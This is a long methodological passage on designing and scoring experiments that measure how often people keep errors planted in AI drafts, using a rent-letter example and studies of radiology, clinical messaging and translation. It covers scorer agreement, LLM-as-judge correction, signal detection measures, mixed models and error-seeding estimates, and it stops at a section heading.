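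The invented averages from the break-even example show how much this can matter. Suppose they break down as follows:

| Arm | Wrong facts per letter | Missing facts per letter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Clean draft | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Seeded draft | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

A team that counted only wrong facts would find 0.10 in both the from-scratch and clean-draft arms. It would conclude that drafts have no benefit and that the break-even share is zero. If it also counted missing facts, it would find that drafts help as long as fewer than a third of the drafts are flawed.

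The people who write the list can unintentionally determine which method scores higher. If they compile it from an AI draft, it will contain many points typical of AI drafts. In the oncology study, a list of self-care advice would have favoured the edited drafts, while a list of actions for the physician to take would have favoured the manual replies. Experts should therefore write the list from the source material and the office's rules before they see any draft. False statements about points not on the list should be counted separately, since longer texts have more room for them.

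Do and colleagues' 2026 study of video descriptions contains a small example of a required fact that all three groups of writers could include. Thirty novices each described one cooking video from scratch and edited AI drafts for four others. Some drafts came from a bare instruction to describe the scene. Others came from a longer prompt with professional guidelines, and an experienced describer judged these much better. One video displayed the instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, and both AI drafts for it left this out.

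| Starting point | Stated the baking powder |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 14 of 16 |
| Better draft | 5 of 8 |
| Poorer draft | 1 of 6 |

People who had no draft nearly always noticed the instruction about baking powder, so it was not hard to see. Do and colleagues suggest that people with the poorer draft were too busy repairing it to notice what was missing. Editors deleted an average of 11 passages per video from the poorer draft, compared with one from the better draft. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, and it is a single fact in a single video. But counting false statements would not have revealed the omission, because none of the people who left out the baking powder wrote anything untrue about it.

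### Equal time, sources and tools

The same novices took an average of 38 minutes to describe a cooking video from scratch, 30 minutes with the poorer draft and 14 minutes with the better one. Letting people stop when they are satisfied therefore means comparing 38 minutes of work with 14, while giving everyone 20 minutes means comparing half-finished descriptions written from scratch with finished ones edited from the better draft.

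The right time limit depends on what the office will do with the time that AI drafts save. If it will send more letters, it should let officers stop when they like and report the time taken alongside the errors. If it would rather improve accuracy, it should give everyone as long as writing from scratch takes, and ask officers with a draft to use the remaining time for checking. A strict limit shorter than that mainly tests speed, and officers writing from scratch will leave out facts because they run out of time.

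An equal time limit can also put the group with AI at a disadvantage. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* describes a trial in Japan from January 2021 in which physicians had two minutes to diagnose each written case. One group read only the case, while the other also had to read the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses in that time.

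All participants and the AI should have the same source material. In the video study, one draft mentioned chili sauce because the AI had read the video's YouTube description, which the editors could not see. The video showed only a red sauce. One editor changed it to ketchup, and nobody could have determined which sauce it was from the materials provided. When a draft contains correct information that participants can't look up, the people editing it have an advantage over those writing from scratch, and that advantage is unrelated to drafting.

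Tools are harder to equalise now that chatbots are so easy to use. An officer in the from-scratch arm who asks one to write the letter has in effect switched arms without the researchers knowing. Hazra and colleagues disabled copying from their editing page, partly for this reason, after participants in pilot studies copied the abstracts and edited them elsewhere. But the from-scratch arm should keep the spelling checker, standard paragraphs and old letters that officers normally use, because removing them would exaggerate the benefit of AI.

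### When the blank page is a template

The experiment closest to the three-arm design is the pilot in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024). Three readers, one board-certified radiologist and two residents, each reported once on the same 20 chest CT scans. They started from an AI draft for about half of the scans and from a standard template describing a normal chest for the rest. GPT-4 made the drafts by inserting findings from each scan's original report into the same template. For half of the scans, it also introduced one to three errors, such as adding an abnormality the patient did not have or omitting one they did.

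An experienced radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors. Reports averaged 0.27 errors with AI drafts (30 reports) and 0.38 with the template (29 reports, because one was lost to a recording fault). Median reporting time was 435 seconds with drafts and 573 with the template. Acosta and colleagues conclude that drafts may make reporting faster without compromising accuracy, even when some drafts contain errors.

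The result on accuracy is far too uncertain for that. The two averages correspond to about 8 errors in one group of reports and 11 in the other. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations, treating the reports as independent, gives a 95% range of 0.45 fewer to 0.23 more errors per report with the drafts, so the drafts could have eliminated significant errors or increased them by 60%. Narrowing the margin to ±0.1 errors per report would take about 340 reports for each way of working.

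With only three readers, one person's habits can also change the result. The third reader took longer on average with the drafts (1,015 seconds, up from 947), while the other two got faster. Only one radiologist scored the reports, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed.

The safety of the seeded drafts is even less certain. The figure of 0.27 combines reports that began with sound drafts and reports that began with flawed ones. Acosta and colleagues say that neither group differed significantly from the template, but with roughly 15 reports in each, only a very large difference would have been significant. Even if the readers had corrected every planted error in 15 seeded drafts, the true share of such drafts that still contain an error after editing could be as high as 18%.

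The drafts also contained findings from the original reports, so a correct draft showed the reader what another radiologist had already seen in the scan. A real AI system would have to find the abnormalities itself. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, true or false, which helped readers locate false findings that had been added but not real ones that had been left out. The template contained no findings, so it gave readers neither kind of help. A fairer comparison would use drafts that an AI system wrote from the scans alone, as Acosta and colleagues recommend for a larger trial.

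The template also contains prewritten findings, such as the absence of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). If the patient has an effusion, a reader who signs the template unchanged has retained an error. Acosta and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of prewritten text, one of which was wrong about every abnormal patient. The comparison is sensible because radiologists commonly work from templates, but it only shows whether AI drafts are better than templates. A hospital whose radiologists dictate freely could get a different result.

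A second study from 2024 separated the effect of the template from that of the AI. *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* compared three ways of reporting on chest X-rays: free text, a structured template, and the same template with an AI tool's findings already filled in.

| | Average time | Completeness and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 85.8 seconds | Lowest |
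| Template | 85.6 seconds | Higher than free text |
| Template filled in by AI | 66.8 seconds | Higher than free text, no significant difference from the template |

The template improved the reports, and the AI saved time. Researchers who had compared the AI-filled template only with free text would have credited the AI with both benefits. However, templates do not always reduce errors. *Structured reporting in radiology*, a systematic review, lists a 2012 study by Hawkins and colleagues in which prefilled templates alone changed neither the error rate nor the dictation time.

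The housing office faces the same choice. If officers normally start from a standard letter, comparing AI drafts with that letter shows what the office would gain by switching to AI. Comparing them with an empty page shows how much any prewritten text helps. A team that can run only one comparison should use the officers' current practice as the baseline and label it accurately.

### When the same people do both

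Testing the same people with and without drafts saves money and removes differences between individuals. But what people do in one condition can carry over into the next.

The oncologists always wrote their own replies first. In the second stage they answered new messages, according to an earlier version of the paper (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*), so they could not simply repeat themselves. But they had more practice and perhaps less patience, and the study cannot separate those effects from the effect of the drafts. The physicians judged 22% of the situations medically severe in the first stage and 34% in the second. Both stages drew on the same 100 scenarios, so the increase came from something other than the cases, whether the order, the drafts, or chance.

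That shift makes it more worrying that, with drafts, the physicians judged more of the situations severe but were less inclined to tell patients to seek urgent care. This difference was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. The physicians also thought that, if left unedited, 11 of the 156 drafts they assessed could cause severe harm and one could cause death. They made larger changes to the drafts they considered harmful. But the study did not count the errors in the finished replies, so it has neither a retention rate nor a value for E.

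Having half of the participants start by editing AI drafts and the other half start by writing from scratch balances practice and fatigue, but it does not remove carry-over that works in only one direction. An officer who has edited five AI letters may borrow their structure when writing the sixth from scratch, and one who has just caught an AI error may check the next clean draft more carefully than usual. Researchers can look for such effects by comparing results from each person's first task with results from the whole session. If they differ, the first-task results are more trustworthy, though they rest on less data. Using separate groups for editing and writing avoids the problem but requires more people.

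Nobody should both write and edit the same letter, because a person who has worked out the deadline from the file will recognise a wrong one at once. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the same medical students did both tasks. In an examination in May 2025, 104 first-year students at Yale wrote up a consultation with an actor playing a patient. Afterwards, 47 volunteers from the group received a note that an AI scribe had made from the recording and submitted a second version of their own note, using the AI's as they saw fit. Raters who did not know which version they were reading scored both on ten elements.

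The AI notes made little difference. The largest change was in the "chief complaint", the line that gives the reason for the patient's visit, where the average score fell from 69 to 60 out of 100. A full score required the duration of the symptoms, and only 8 of the 47 AI notes included it there. Some students apparently copied the shorter wording and lost a fact they had already written down. The evidence for the drop is weak, because the p-value was 0.05 and one such result among ten tested elements is not surprising. Nine of the 12 weakest students improved and eight of the strongest got worse, but Talwalkar and colleagues point out that extreme scores tend to move towards the average on a second attempt.

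This experiment measured what an AI note adds once a person has thought the case through, whereas in a clinic the AI's note comes first. Talwalkar and colleagues had students write their own notes first to protect their reasoning, and they acknowledge that this order may explain why so little changed. They call for trials that compare starting with the AI's note to starting with one's own. No group revised its notes without AI, so the effect of a second look is also unknown.

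Some evidence suggests that the order matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about research on AI health advice, reports that laypeople and physicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. A write-first arm is therefore a useful fourth arm for testing a possible safeguard, but it cannot replace the from-scratch arm or ordinary editing.

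### Does it matter that the draft came from an AI?

Researchers sometimes leave out the from-scratch arm and compare wrong AI advice with correct AI advice. Qazi and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

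| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors did no harm in the three cases without any, the reasoning score in the flawed cases fell by about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, and the rest could not have been misled by advice they never read. Researchers should still compare everyone as assigned, because those who ignore the AI may differ from those who use it. (The choice matters in clinics too, where pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians made little use of draft replies.)

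Qazi and colleagues measured the difference between flawed and sound AI assistance, but not how the physicians would have done alone. Even an AI that was wrong half of the time improved their reasoning if they would have scored 65% unaided, but worsened it if they would have scored 80%. AEA RCT Registry's *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* describes a separate trial of 50 AI-trained doctors that compares aided with unaided reasoning. But an unaided score from one trial can be compared with an aided score from another only if the cases, scoring and doctors are alike.

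The Japanese trial had an unaided group from the start. According to *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 11 physicians had the AI's list and 11 did not, and the list contained the correct diagnosis in eight of the 16 cases. The errors were the AI's own rather than planted, so the cases it got wrong may have been harder. The unaided group provides a check on this by showing how difficult each case was without the AI. Researchers who use an AI's own errors need that check even more than those who plant errors.

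Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection to the trial in Pakistan. They argue that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. If a colleague's wrong suggestion would have done the same damage, the result shows only that bad advice is harmful, and there is no reason to call the effect automation bias.

The best direct evidence supports them. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was accurate for six and wrong for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the physicians believed it came from an AI and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made both groups much less accurate, and the label made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just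 as much. When the advice was wrong, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians never gave the right diagnosis.

Gaube and colleagues deliberately left out a group without advice. They argue that checking somebody else's answer is a different task from producing one's own, so a comparison with unaided work changes two things at once. That justifies adding another arm, but it is a poor reason to omit the from-scratch arm. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system is choosing between those two tasks, and it doesn't matter to a patient whether harm comes from automation bias or ordinary credulity.

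If people check a machine's draft less carefully than a colleague's, changing what they believe about the machine may reduce the harm from missed errors. If they check every draft equally badly, beliefs about AI are the wrong target, and better access to the source material may help more. Researchers can find out which is true by adding a human-draft arm, in which people edit a colleague's draft containing the same planted error.

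An AI's draft differs from a colleague's in its prose and in what editors believe about it. Hazra and colleagues' 2025 experiment with scientific abstracts shows how to separate the two. The 297 participants each edited three abstracts, either the published ones or versions that GPT-4o had written from the same papers. Only some participants knew which kind they had. Each could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of their edited abstracts, chosen at random.

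| | Characters changed, source hidden | Characters changed, source disclosed | Accepted, source hidden | Accepted, source disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 310 | 248 | 73.0% | 73.6% |
| AI-written | 245 | 211 | 70.6% | 77.3% |

When the source was hidden, people edited AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones, which must be due to the text itself. They also found the AI-written abstracts easier to read. Participants with doctorates, however, edited the AI-written abstracts more. Disclosing the source reduced editing of human-written abstracts by about 62 characters, perhaps because people hesitate to rewrite a fellow researcher's work. It reduced editing of AI-written ones by about 35, which could be chance. So the experiment gives no sign that people are more reluctant to edit AI writing than human writing. But the abstracts contained no planted errors, and most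 edits concerned style, so the experiment cannot show whether people would catch a false result more often in one kind of abstract than the other.

For the rent letter, a team could plant the same wrong deadline in an AI's draft and in an officer's draft, and tell half of the participants in each group who wrote it. What they are told would be true, so the only deception would be not mentioning the planted error. If participants leave the deadline uncorrected in 60% of the AI's letters and 55% of the officer's, most of the problem lies in editing text they didn't write. If the figures are 60% and 30%, something about the AI's draft makes people careless, and the gap among participants who weren't told the source will show whether the cause is the prose or the label.

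Adding four more groups is expensive, and a team that only wants to know whether drafts are safe to introduce can do without them. But in an office where trainees already draft letters for senior officers to sign, the AI should be compared with the human-draft arm, because senior officers there stopped writing from scratch long ago and AI drafts would replace the trainees' drafts.

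## How are retained errors scored and analysed?

Once the officers have finished, someone on the team has to use the letters and the record of planted errors to decide what happened to each planted error.

### Six outcomes for a planted error

In the earlier example of the wrong 14-day deadline, officers kept the error word for word, paraphrased it, deleted it, corrected it or replaced it with a new error. They could also have softened it, as in "You normally have about 14 days to appeal." Keeping, paraphrasing and softening an error all count as retention.

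If a scorer is unsure, they can ask what a tenant who believed the letter would do. Someone who reads "about 14 days" may give up on day 15, so softening does not remove the error. If the letter now says "You have a limited time to appeal", the error counts as deleted because nothing false is left, even though the tenant still lacks the deadline. Researchers should publish the count for each outcome, since some readers will want to treat softened errors differently.

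For a planted omission, leaving the gap counts as keeping the error, and restoring the missing fact counts as correcting it.

Real edits can be hard to classify. One draft that Do and colleagues gave to volunteers wrongly described a black circle as surrounding the yellow centre of a neuron, when it surrounded only the centre of one section. Two of 15 editors changed the phrase. One deleted the word "center" and the other wrote "center of the yellow body of the neuron". Scorers could easily disagree about whether either edit is a correction, so the answer key should include borderline wordings from the pilot and a ruling on each.

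### Large edits that leave the error in

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Suppose the draft reads, "Your rent will rise from £800 to £840 a month on 1 May. You have 14 days to appeal." An officer rewrites it as "From 1 May you will pay £840 a month instead of £800. Please send any appeal within two weeks."

The rewritten letter has an edit distance of 17 words from the 19-word draft, ignoring capitals and punctuation, but it still contains the error. An officer who only changes "14" to "28" has an edit distance of one and produces a correct letter. Searching the letters for "14 days" would miss "two weeks" and wrongly count the error as removed.

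Editors often make large changes of this kind. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians often turn paragraphs into bullet lists, move information between sections and cut repetition. Obvious faults can also draw attention away from subtle ones. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), a study of people correcting machine translations, describes editors who fixed the obvious problems in a sentence but left in an error of meaning that did not make the sentence read badly.

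### Blind scoring and double scoring

Scorers who know which officers had a checklist may judge doubtful cases in those officers' favour. The team should therefore remove names, dates and tracked changes from the letters, and present letters from all arms together in random order. Letters written from scratch may still be recognisable because they are shorter. Scorers can guess the arm of each letter after scoring it, and the team can report how often the guesses were right.

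Scoring in two steps also helps. Scorers first mark every required fact in every letter as correct, wrong or missing, without seeing the draft. The team then compares the wrong and missing facts with the record of planted errors.

Two people should score each letter independently, or at least a large random sample of the letters, and a third should settle disagreements. The team should report Cohen's kappa as well as the percentage of agreement:

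κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two scorers each mark 90 of 100 errors as retained, and they agree on 88. By chance alone they would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is only 0.33. In 16 cases at least one scorer thought the officer had removed the error, but both thought so in only four of them.

### Using a language model as the scorer

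A language model can score thousands of letters quickly, but some of its scores will be wrong. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random mistakes, which tend to make groups look more alike than they are, from systematic ones, which can make a difference appear where none exists. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model that is right 95% of the time can badly distort a result if its mistakes are related to what the researchers are comparing.

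Suppose that officers with and without a checklist both leave in 40% of the planted errors, but those with the checklist reword more of them. Because the model misses some paraphrases, it detects 95% of the retained errors in the group without the checklist and only 75% in the group with it. If it never classifies a removed error as retained, the measured retention rates will be 38% and 30%. The checklist will appear to reduce retention by eight percentage points when it has no effect on retention, even though the model scored 94% of the errors correctly.

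To catch this, people should score a sample that covers every arm and every kind of error and includes many paraphrases, before they see how the model scored it. Do and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify most of their volunteers' edits, and two researchers then confirmed or changed each label. This check is thorough, but the researchers were themselves editing AI output, so the model's labels could have anchored them.

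Agreement between models is a poor substitute for human scoring. In *SciIntBench* (2026), two models judging other models' answers agreed almost perfectly with each other (κ = 0.94), but less well with the majority of three human annotators (0.86 and 0.87). In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used three models from different companies to judge whether AI reviewers had found planted errors in scientific papers. The three models were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 judgements. Their scoring was therefore consistent, but the researchers compared it with a human's scoring on only one paper.

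A small human sample also leaves a lot of doubt. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts and had a model score the AI reviews. Alharbi withheld the source of each review from the scoring model, and a review got credit only if it identified both the location and the nature of an error. Alharbi rescored 63 of the verdicts and agreed with 92.1% of them, but with a sample that small, the true agreement rate could be between about 83% and 97%.

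If the human sample is large enough, researchers can use it to correct the model's results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978, which for retention becomes:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of retained errors that the model labels as retained, and specificity is the share of removed errors that it labels as removed. With a reported rate of 35%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the corrected rate is 0.30 ÷ 0.75, or 40%. If people have scored 100 retained and 100 removed errors, uncertainty about the model's accuracy alone gives this figure a margin of about ±5 points. When the model's accuracy differs between arms, as in the checklist example, each arm needs its own human-scored sample and correction.

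### Why false corrections count

An officer who changed every figure in the letter would retain no wrong figures but would make the letter useless. Tests of AI reviewers have the same problem. Litvak acknowledges that the benchmark of 100 planted errors does not measure false positives, so a tool that objected to every sentence could get a perfect score. Zubeldia and colleagues also gave their reviewers clean copies of the papers, and for most systems less than 10% of the objections were false.

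Research on translation shows how much a count of retained errors can leave out. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), professional translators and specialists in language-processing software corrected machine translations of specialised texts.

| What the editors did | Software specialists | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wrong text | 255 | 194 |
| Changed wrong text but left it wrong | 30 | 33 |
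| Left wrong text alone | 68 | 131 |
| Changed correct text harmlessly | 99 | 49 |
| Spoiled correct text | 33 | 26 |

The specialists left 28% of the wrong passages wrong, compared with 46% for the translators, but they also spoiled more correct ones. These false corrections made up a quarter of the errors in the specialists' finished translations and a seventh in the translators'. (The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.)

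In an editing experiment, the measure is:

false correction rate = correct facts that editors made wrong ÷ correct facts in the drafts they edited

Researchers need to list the correct facts in advance, as well as the planted errors. Rewording "£840 a month" as "£840 monthly" is not a false correction, because the fact is still right.

### Catching errors or changing everything

Officers may catch more errors because they have become better at telling errors from correct output, or because they have become more suspicious of everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that these explanations call for opposite remedies and that a single accuracy score cannot distinguish them. Signal detection theory can distinguish them, using the luggage-search researchers' measures of sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), and caution, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate.

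For editing, H is the share of planted errors that an officer removes, and F is the share of correct facts that the officer changes as if they were wrong. A higher d′ means the officer is better at telling wrong statements from correct ones, and a lower c means the officer is more willing to change statements.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Editor B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 |

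Editor B catches more errors than Editor A but is worse at telling errors from correct facts. If A became suspicious enough to change 30% of the correct facts too, and d′ stayed the same, A would catch about 84% of the errors, more than B does.

The difference matters most when errors are rare. Suppose a draft letter has ten facts, one of them wrong, and that changing a wrong fact always corrects it while changing a correct fact always spoils it. A's letters will contain an average of 0.4 missed errors and 0.9 false corrections, or 1.3 wrong facts. B's will contain 0.2 and 2.7, or 2.9 in total. B's letters would have fewer wrong facts than A's only if more than half the facts in the draft were wrong. However, missed errors may do more harm than false corrections.

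The sign of c depends on what the researchers treat as the signal. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a negative c means a tendency to reject the AI's work, while in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) it means a tendency to accept it. Researchers who report c therefore have to state which tendency a negative value indicates.

Rates of 0 or 1 are also a problem because their z-scores are infinite, and many officers will make no false corrections. A common fix, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. However, this makes d′ depend on the number of facts on the list. An officer who removes all six planted errors and makes no false corrections gets a d′ of 3.2 if the list has ten correct facts and 3.6 if it has 30. Researchers should therefore use the same number of facts for everyone, and individual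 scores based on so few errors are still rough.

### A model with people and errors in it

Averages of retention rates ignore two facts about the data: some officers are more careful than others, and some errors are harder to spot. A logistic mixed model allows for both. For an experiment with a warning, it could be:

log odds that person i retains error j = β₀ + β₁ × warned + β₂ × position + uᵢ + wⱼ

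The odds are the chance of retaining the error divided by the chance of removing it. The model uses the logarithm of the odds so that the predicted chance of retention stays between 0% and 100%.

| Term | What it does |
|---|---|
| β₀ | Sets the starting point: an unwarned, average person facing an average error that comes first in the session |
| β₁ | Measures the effect of the warning |
| β₂ | Measures how retention changes with each further planted error |
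| uᵢ | Allows person i to be more or less careful than average in every letter |
| wⱼ | Allows error j to be harder or easier than average for everybody |

The last two terms, uᵢ and wⱼ, are random effects for people and errors. The software treats both people and errors as samples from larger populations and estimates how widely each varies. The uᵢ term serves the same purpose as the design effect, while wⱼ widens the margin of error to reflect the team's choice of errors. Estimating the variation among errors requires more than a handful of them.

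Suppose an average unwarned officer retains an average first error 40% of the time, and the warning halves the odds. The odds fall from 0.67 to 0.33, which is a retention rate of 25%. For a more careful officer who retains the same error only 14% of the time, halving the odds reduces the rate to 8%. The same β₁ therefore means a drop of 15 points for one officer and about seven for the other. Researchers should report the average change in percentage points as well as the odds ratio.

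If the warning might work on some errors and not others, the model also needs a term that lets the warning's effect vary between errors. Without one, a warning that helps greatly with three errors out of ten can appear to help reliably with errors in general.

A variant of this model estimates d′. Its data include correct facts as well as planted errors, its outcome is whether the officer changed each one, and it uses z instead of the log odds. The coefficient for whether a statement is wrong is d′. The model can include officers who made no false corrections without adding half-counts to their data.

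### Estimating the native errors that everyone missed

Planted errors can also help estimate how many native errors remain in the finished letters. The idea comes from software testing. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, credits it to H. D. Mills and compares it to how biologists estimate animal and fish populations by marking some individuals and counting how many turn up in a later catch.

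estimated native errors = native errors found × planted errors ÷ planted errors found

Suppose officers find 12 of 20 planted errors and nine native ones. They found 60% of the planted errors, so if they also found 60% of the native errors, there were 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 native errors and they missed six. The estimate is rough even if the method is sound. Finding 12 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from 39% to 78%, which would put the number of native errors between 12 and 23.

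In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) report the numbers needed for such an estimate. Their GPT-5 checker found 60% of the 90 errors they planted in copies of five of their own papers. It also flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published AI papers, and people who checked 316 of these flags confirmed 83%. By Mills's method, the average paper would contain about 4.7 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60 = 6.5 real mistakes.

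All of this assumes that native and planted errors are equally easy to find. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested that assumption on 408 versions of 17 programs that did the same job, with one planted error in each version. Planted and native errors were about equally hard to find overall, but difficulty varied widely among errors of the same type. Occasionally a planted error corrected a native one.

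*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) found a larger discrepancy. In the one program with real faults, sets of automatic tests caught an average of 77% of those faults and 75% of the faults that software had generated by making small changes to the code. In seven other programs, experienced engineers had written the faults by hand, and the tests caught an average of 22 percentage points fewer of these than of the generated ones, partly because the people who assembled the handwritten faults had thrown out those that many tests caught.

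These experiments used automatic tests, not human readers. The AI reviewers that Teo and colleagues tested showed the opposite pattern, catching planted errors more often than real ones. The bias could therefore be in either direction, and it greatly affects the estimate of missed errors. If officers catch only 40% of native errors, the nine they found imply about 22 in total and 13 missed, more than twice the original estimate of six. If they catch 75%, there were 12 in total and they missed three.

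Estimating easy and hard errors separately reduces the problem. Suppose the officers found nine of ten easy planted errors and three of ten hard ones, and that five of the native errors they found were easy and four were hard. The estimate is then 5 ÷ 0.9 + 4 ÷ 0.3, or about 19 native errors, instead of the 15 estimated by pooling easy and hard errors. This method still requires that native errors are classified correctly and that hard native errors are no harder to find than hard planted ones.

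The 1977 report also describes a method that needs no planted errors. Two people check the same text independently, and the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many errors each missed. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 25, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25 ÷ 6, or about 83. A team can use this method when two experts check its clean drafts for native errors. The estimate will be too low if some errors are so hard to see that both experts miss them.

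### What to fix in a preregistration

Every choice in this scoring and analysis can change the result, so the team should write them down before anybody sees an edited letter. The preregistration should fix:

- the planted errors, their correct versions, their severity weights and the rulings on borderline wordings
- which of the six outcomes count as retained, and which single comparison is the main test
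- the list of correct facts for counting false corrections, and the definitions of H, F and c
- how the team will blind the scorers, how many letters two people will score, and who will settle disagreements
- the exact version and prompt of any scoring model, the size of the human sample, and the accuracy in each arm below which people will score everything
- the number of participants, the full formula of the mixed model, and which term to drop first if the software cannot fit it
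- what happens to unfinished letters, participants who guessed the purpose, and planted errors that turn out to be correct

The choice of scoring model belongs on the list because *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* warns that a different model or prompt can change an effect's size and even its direction. The team can use pilot data to make any of these decisions if it excludes the pilot letters from the main analysis. The registration contains the answer key, so the team should keep it private until the last participant has finished.

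## Do stakes and fatigue change how carefully people check?

An officer who edits rent letters for an experiment knows that no tenant will lose a right of appeal because of a missed mistake. The officer is also rested, has no phone to answer, and knows that somebody will look closely at the results. Each of these differences from ordinary work could change the retention rate.

| In the laboratory | Likely effect on retention | Reason |
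|---|---|---|
| No tenant or patient can come to harm | Raises it | A missed error has no victim |
| Nobody can sue or discipline the editor | Raises it | A missed error costs the editor nothing |
| The session is short | Lowers it | Editors have less time to get tired or bored |
| The task is new | Probably lowers it | Editors haven't learned to skim yet, though they may not know where to look things up either |
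| Researchers are watching | Lowers it | People take more care when they expect somebody to examine their work |
| Nothing else needs doing | Lowers it | Editors can give the letter their full attention |

Four of the six differences should lower retention, but one large effect can outweigh several small ones. Suppose officers leave in 50% of errors at work. If the lack of consequences adds between 5 and 20 percentage points in the laboratory, and the easier conditions subtract between 5 and 20, the laboratory rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The effects may also depend on one another. An officer who dreads complaints but has 40 letters to send by five o'clock may check no more than a colleague with the same workload who isn't worried about complaints. We therefore can't predict from theory whether the laboratory rate will be higher or lower than the rate at work.

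### Very large payments

The easiest way to raise the stakes in a laboratory is to pay people for being right. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this on 1,236 university students in Nairobi, with questions people often get wrong. Some students could earn a standard bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) for a correct answer. Others could earn 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income.

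One pair of questions had tempting wrong answers. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. The other questions asked students to work out probabilities, choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, or estimate quantities.

| Task | Correct with standard bonus | Change with large bonus | Extra time with large bonus |
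|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | +10 points | 35% |
| Probabilities, given as percentages | 11% | −3 points | 47% |
| Probabilities, given as counts with a diagram | 25% | +8 points | 52% |
| Testing a rule about numbers and colours | 19% | −5 points | 30% |
| Testing a rule about under-age drinking | 59% | +3 points | 28% |

The students spent much longer on every task when they could earn the large bonus, but the only statistically significant improvement was a ten-point gain on the questions with tempting answers. The large bonus did not reduce anchoring either. Before estimating a quantity, students compared it with an arbitrary number close to 20 or 80, derived from their phone number and year of birth. Each extra point in that number raised their estimates by about half a point, whichever bonus they could earn.

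These results surprised people who run such experiments. Enke and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly professional researchers, to predict the results, and on average they expected the large bonus to improve performance by about 25%.

Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people resist a tempting first answer but does not supply a method they lack. If so, stakes might matter more for editing than for most of these puzzles. An officer who doubts "You have 14 days to appeal" only has to open the file to find that the limit is 28 days. But an officer who does not understand how the appeal period works can spend twice as long on the letter and still miss a wrong inference. A large bonus should therefore reduce retention of wrong facts more than retention of wrong inferences. The study can't confirm this because participants in Nairobi had no source document to check.

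The experiment also does not rule out moderate benefits on some tasks. For the two most abstract tasks, it rules out gains of more than 3 or 4 points, but for the others the true gain could be as high as 14 to 18 points. An 18-point drop in retention would matter a lot to a housing office.

Small bonuses look less promising. Students worked no longer for the standard bonus than for no bonus, and their answers were only slightly better. They always did the unpaid questions first, so practice could explain the slight improvement. Offering officers an extra pound per correct letter probably doesn't recreate the pressure of real work.

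### Having to answer for mistakes

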